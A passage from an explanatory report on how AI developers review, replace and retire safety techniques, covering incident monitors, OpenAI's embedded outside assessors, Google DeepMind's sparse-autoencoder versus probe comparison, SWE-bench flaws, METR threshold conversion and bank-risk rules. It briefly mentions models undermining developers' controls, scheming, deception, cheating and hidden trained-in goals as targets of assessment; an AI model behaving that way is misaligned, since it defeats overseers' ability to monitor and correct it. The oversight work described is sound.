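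This clause would have drawbacks. Writing 200 new incidents for every model is expensive. A monitor that catches exactly 90% of incidents on average would miss the target almost half the time by chance, so the developer needs a better monitor or a rule for repeating the test. A failed test would also stop agents that other teams depend on, including some doing safety research. The people who write the incidents would come under pressure to make them easier to catch, and the trustees would find that hard to detect from outside.

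## Reviewing, replacing and retiring a technique

An expiry date obliges a developer to look at its monitor again, but the people who built the monitor may simply renew it, or replace it with something that has the same faults. A procedure that guards against both has six steps:

1. Name in advance the events and measurements that will start a review.
2. Give the review to people who neither chose nor built the technique.
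3. Run the old technique and its possible replacement on the same models.
4. Convert every threshold that depends on the old technique.
5. Set a date after which nobody may rely on the old technique.
6. Record the reasons for the change.

### Choosing what starts a review

The arrival of a new frontier model is a simple review trigger. Measurements need more care because some of them look better as the technique gets worse. A monitor that misses more incidents raises fewer alerts, so a rule that requires a review when alerts double will not trigger one in this case. The sign of this mistake is that staff keep learning of incidents from customers or network logs, but nobody has called a review.

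Comparing several methods is safer than relying on one. OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test a model. If scores on the fixed tests improve from one model to the next while the audits find more problems, at least one of the two methods needs a review.

A trigger can also fire too often. If a monitor really catches 92% of incidents and the developer tests it on 50, it will score below 90% about one time in five by chance. Staff who have sat through several pointless reviews will start to ignore the trigger, and a growing list of exceptions is a sign of this. Repeating the test on 50 fresh incidents, and calling a full review only if the monitor fails again, cuts the false alarms to about one in 23.

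### Why owners review late

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when the choice was their own. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* describes the experiment, in which 240 students each played a finance executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half the students first chose which division would receive $10 million, and the other half read that a predecessor had chosen. Within each half, some students then read that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others read that it had done badly. All of them then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

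Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13.1 million on average, while the other three groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Giving a struggling division more can be sensible because it may need the money more, but students who inherited a failing choice saw the same figures and gave about $3.5 million less. Staw therefore attributed the difference to people justifying their own decisions. The effect is known as escalation of commitment.

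Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little evidence of the effect in seven comparisons involving advertising and product-design decisions, with 365 participants. A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that personal responsibility, among many other influences, tends to increase later commitment. The Many Labs project (2014) replicated a related effect in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people, who said they were more likely to go to a game in bad weather if they had paid for the ticket. That effect was reliable but small. Escalation is probably real, but Staw's first result is a poor guide to its size in any given organisation.

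Evidence from real companies is scarcer and more useful here. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may judge the loans more clearly because they didn't approve them. They also have a selfish reason to write the loans off quickly, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors. A new head of safety might scrap a good monitor for the same reason, so a technique still needs a fair test when the reviewer changes.

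Reviews can also be late without escalation. The people who know how to test a monitor are usually its owners, who are busy answering its alerts. Outside reviewers therefore need access and time as well as independence.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation". In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research published its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The main source for the METR and Goodfire agreements is OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good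 Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed; a further assessment of the monitors is agreed in outline | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
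| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Much of this work reviews techniques as well as models. Transluce will examine the tests and METR the monitors, and Apollo's last question is whether reading the chain of thought still works. Apollo also appears to have had real influence over its questions. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out the same four as claims that every developer should be able to make.

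The assessors' independence varies. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. It can ask for more access during the work, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* adds that Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025. Goodfire preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers, which gives it reason both to protect its reputation and to keep its customers happy.

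Apollo and Transluce have better publication rights than some earlier reviewers had. Both can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto an entire METR review, though it removed nothing.

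Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Tomek Korbak, who led the position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees.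 The company replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like", and Apollo Research had itself asked for employee-equivalent access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

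Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably the restriction that most hinders detecting when a technique has become obsolete. Safety techniques tend to fail first on the newest models, which are often internal. The public could therefore read that OpenAI's tests work on released models after Transluce has found that they fail on the next one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body that doesn't run the tests would know about the failure.

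Timing is another weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, whereas the pilots last six weeks and four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until such reviews become regular, each will describe how a technique performed on models the company may already have replaced. Transluce's published terms also don't oblige OpenAI to change a test that proves inadequate, though they include a process for escalating disputes.

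### Running both techniques on the same models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made an unusually clear comparison in March 2025, and it went against a technique in which the team had invested heavily. The technique was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. At any point in its work, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, $x$. An SAE learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and rewrites the activity as

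$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point and each $f_i$ measures how strongly a direction is present. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. Researchers hoped that each direction would correspond to one understandable concept, such as a request for something dangerous. No one has to label examples of the concept first, so an SAE might even reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

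The previous year, Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Building it took about 15% of the computing power used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The team compared how well SAEs and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests written to get past a model's safeguards. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's raw activity using labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request not in their training data. The best single SAE direction did much worse. A combination of about 20 directions could fit the training data but worked less well on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

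The team published these results and gave SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found that SAEs gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods across more than 100 datasets, even when labels were scarce or wrong.

Those who continued working on SAEs mostly disputed how far the results applied. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. An Anthropic exercise provided some support for this view. Teams tried to discover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, and three of the four succeeded, with SAEs among their tools. But these three teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

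Both sides can be right, because they are judging SAEs for different jobs. Google DeepMind had good evidence for using linear probes to detect a known kind of harmful request, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs help with exploration. Its team had found SAEs helpful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets, and in December 2025 the company released a new collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. A developer should therefore say which job it is retiring a technique from.

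The case also shows that owners do not always cling to their techniques, since the team tested its own work and published the negative results. But SAEs were relatively easy to abandon, because no regulation or public promise mentioned them and the computing already done for Gemma Scope did not make it harder to use a probe.

Reviews of a technique usually fail because they compare it unfairly with an alternative. The sign is a results table whose columns come from different models, dates or instructions. Google DeepMind avoided this by testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the alternative on the same activations from the same model, and by training the SAEs further before giving up on them.

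### A replacement with the same faults

OpenAI replaced a coding test in February 2026 and had to withdraw its recommended successor five months later. The original SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and checks its fix with the project's tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of these problems, then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that seemed fair.

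By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce parts of some original solutions from memory.

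A model that failed these 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The models were therefore close to the test's limit, and higher scores might have measured memory as much as skill. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for a model, so it gives no estimate of how many of the other 362 had tests that were too lenient.

Some faults in a test become obvious only once models are good enough to solve nearly everything else, which helps explain why 93 developers missed so many. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems. Even if it failed all 82 flawed ones, they would have made up only a quarter of its failures and would have been hard to tell apart from its own mistakes. For a model that scores 80.9%, they could make up 85% of the failures.

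OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set from Scale AI, and withdrew that recommendation in July. An early failure was likely partly because the replacement uses the same basic method, with real projects and tests that programmers originally wrote to check one particular repair. Scale AI chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial use, kept other problems private, and had people add missing requirements to the descriptions. These precautions reduce the old faults but can't rule them out.

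Second, models had already made much progress on it. The best score was about 23% when Scale AI published the test in September 2025, and almost 57% by early February 2026. The comparison is rough because the agent software differed. But at that pace models would gain the remaining 43 points in about six months, and hidden faults in the problems would start to cause most of the failures before then. Even if every problem was sound, the replacement OpenAI was choosing would have a short useful life.

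Before adopting a successor, a developer should subject it to the same audit that led it to reject the original. A small sample is enough to start. If 10% of a new benchmark's problems are flawed, a check of 30 random ones has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The reviewers should read the models' rejected answers as well as the tests, since a correct answer marked wrong is the clearest sign of a fault. Developers should be wary if the case against the old technique is detailed but the case for the new one consists mainly of its designers' documentation.

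OpenAI still had good reason to move to SWE-bench Pro in February. It knew the old test was misleading, and a harder one with some unknown faults could be better for a few months. It would have been safer to call the new test temporary and start work on its successor at once.

### Converting thresholds

A new technique often gives a different number for the same model. METR's enlarged suite of software tasks did this in January 2026. METR measured earlier models again, so anyone can compare the two scales:

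| Model | 50% time horizon on the old suite | On the enlarged suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The models came out three and a half months apart, which implies a doubling time of a little over three months on the old scale and about six on the new. The revision therefore made progress look slower between these two models, but it shortened the doubling time for all models since 2023 by about a month, partly because some of the oldest models scored lower than before. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a ratio of 2.3, which is wrong on either scale.

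If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been below that threshold on the old suite and above it on the new one, although the model hadn't changed. A fixed conversion factor wouldn't work, since one model's figure rose by 56% and the other's by 11%. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale makes three hours on the old suite equivalent to about 4 hours 10 minutes on the new one, but this is a crude estimate from two models with wide margins of error. On the old suite, Opus 4.5's margin ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

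A developer that can't convert a threshold with confidence should apply whichever version is stricter until it has measured more models.

In March METR also corrected its calculations, which reduced recent models' figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. With a doubling time of four months, that equals about one month of progress, so the correction would matter mainly to a developer close to a threshold. But people had already quoted the old figures and used them in forecasts. When this step goes wrong, a chart has a sudden jump on the day the method changed, or a policy still contains a number that nobody can reproduce with the current test. METR names its versions and recalculates old results, which makes both problems easier to spot.

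### Setting an end date

Bank regulators handled the conversion well but took far too long over the end date. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their main measure of market risk was value-at-risk (VaR). A bank's one-day 99% VaR is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. VaR doesn't reflect how large the losses are on those days, but expected shortfall does because it is the average loss over the worst days.

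Suppose two portfolios each face 1,000 equally likely days. On the ten worst days, the first loses $12 million a day and the second loses $100 million a day. On the next 15 worst days, both lose $10 million a day. Both have a 99% VaR of $10 million, but the average loss over the worst 25 days, the 97.5% expected shortfall, is $10.8 million for the first and $46 million for the second.

Regulators chose 97.5% with the old 99% threshold in mind. If losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The new measure therefore requires about as much capital as the old one for ordinary risks, and more when extreme losses are unusually large.

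Mathematicians had published serious criticisms of VaR by 1999. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, acted quickly at first. In July 2009 it kept VaR but added a second calculation based on a period of severe market stress. It proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in May 2012 and published the new standard in January 2016, to take effect in 2019. It then postponed the date to 2022 and, after the Covid-19 pandemic began, to 2023. The European Union later postponed its use of the standard to January 2027, more than 18 years after the crisis.

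Some of the delay improved the rules, because the committee found problems in the 2016 version and revised it in 2019. Banks also had to rebuild their data and models, and governments didn't want their own banks to face stricter rules before foreign competitors did. The European Union, for example, cited uncertainty about American plans. An AI regulator would face the same coordination problem. The quick repair of 2009 probably also reduced the pressure to finish, since banks already had to hold more capital.

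Postponements of a replacement can add up to an excessive delay even when each one is reasonable. The sign of this is that the date has moved twice while the list of unfinished work has barely changed. If the replacement isn't ready by the original date, a developer can discourage further delay by restricting what its agents may do until it is ready, while leaving the old monitor on.

A technique can also be partly retired. Regulators still use VaR to check banks' models, because it is simple to count the days on which losses exceed a limit. At the 99% level, a bank should see about two or three such days in 250 trading days. An old AI monitor can likewise keep running on a small sample for comparison, as long as nobody may cite its results as a reason to let a job proceed.

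### Recording the reasons

The last step takes an afternoon and is easy to skip once the new technique works. Without a record, a team in the next alarm may bring back the old technique because it is familiar, or reject it for a job it could do well.

A useful record of a decision to replace or retire a technique includes the results that counted against the technique, the tasks it is still useful for, and the evidence that would reverse the decision. Later reviewers need these details because they can't test a bare claim that the new technique is "more advanced". For Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the record might read: "SAEs were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2. They are still useful for exploring datasets. We should reconsider them for detection if a new version matches the probe on unfamiliar requests."
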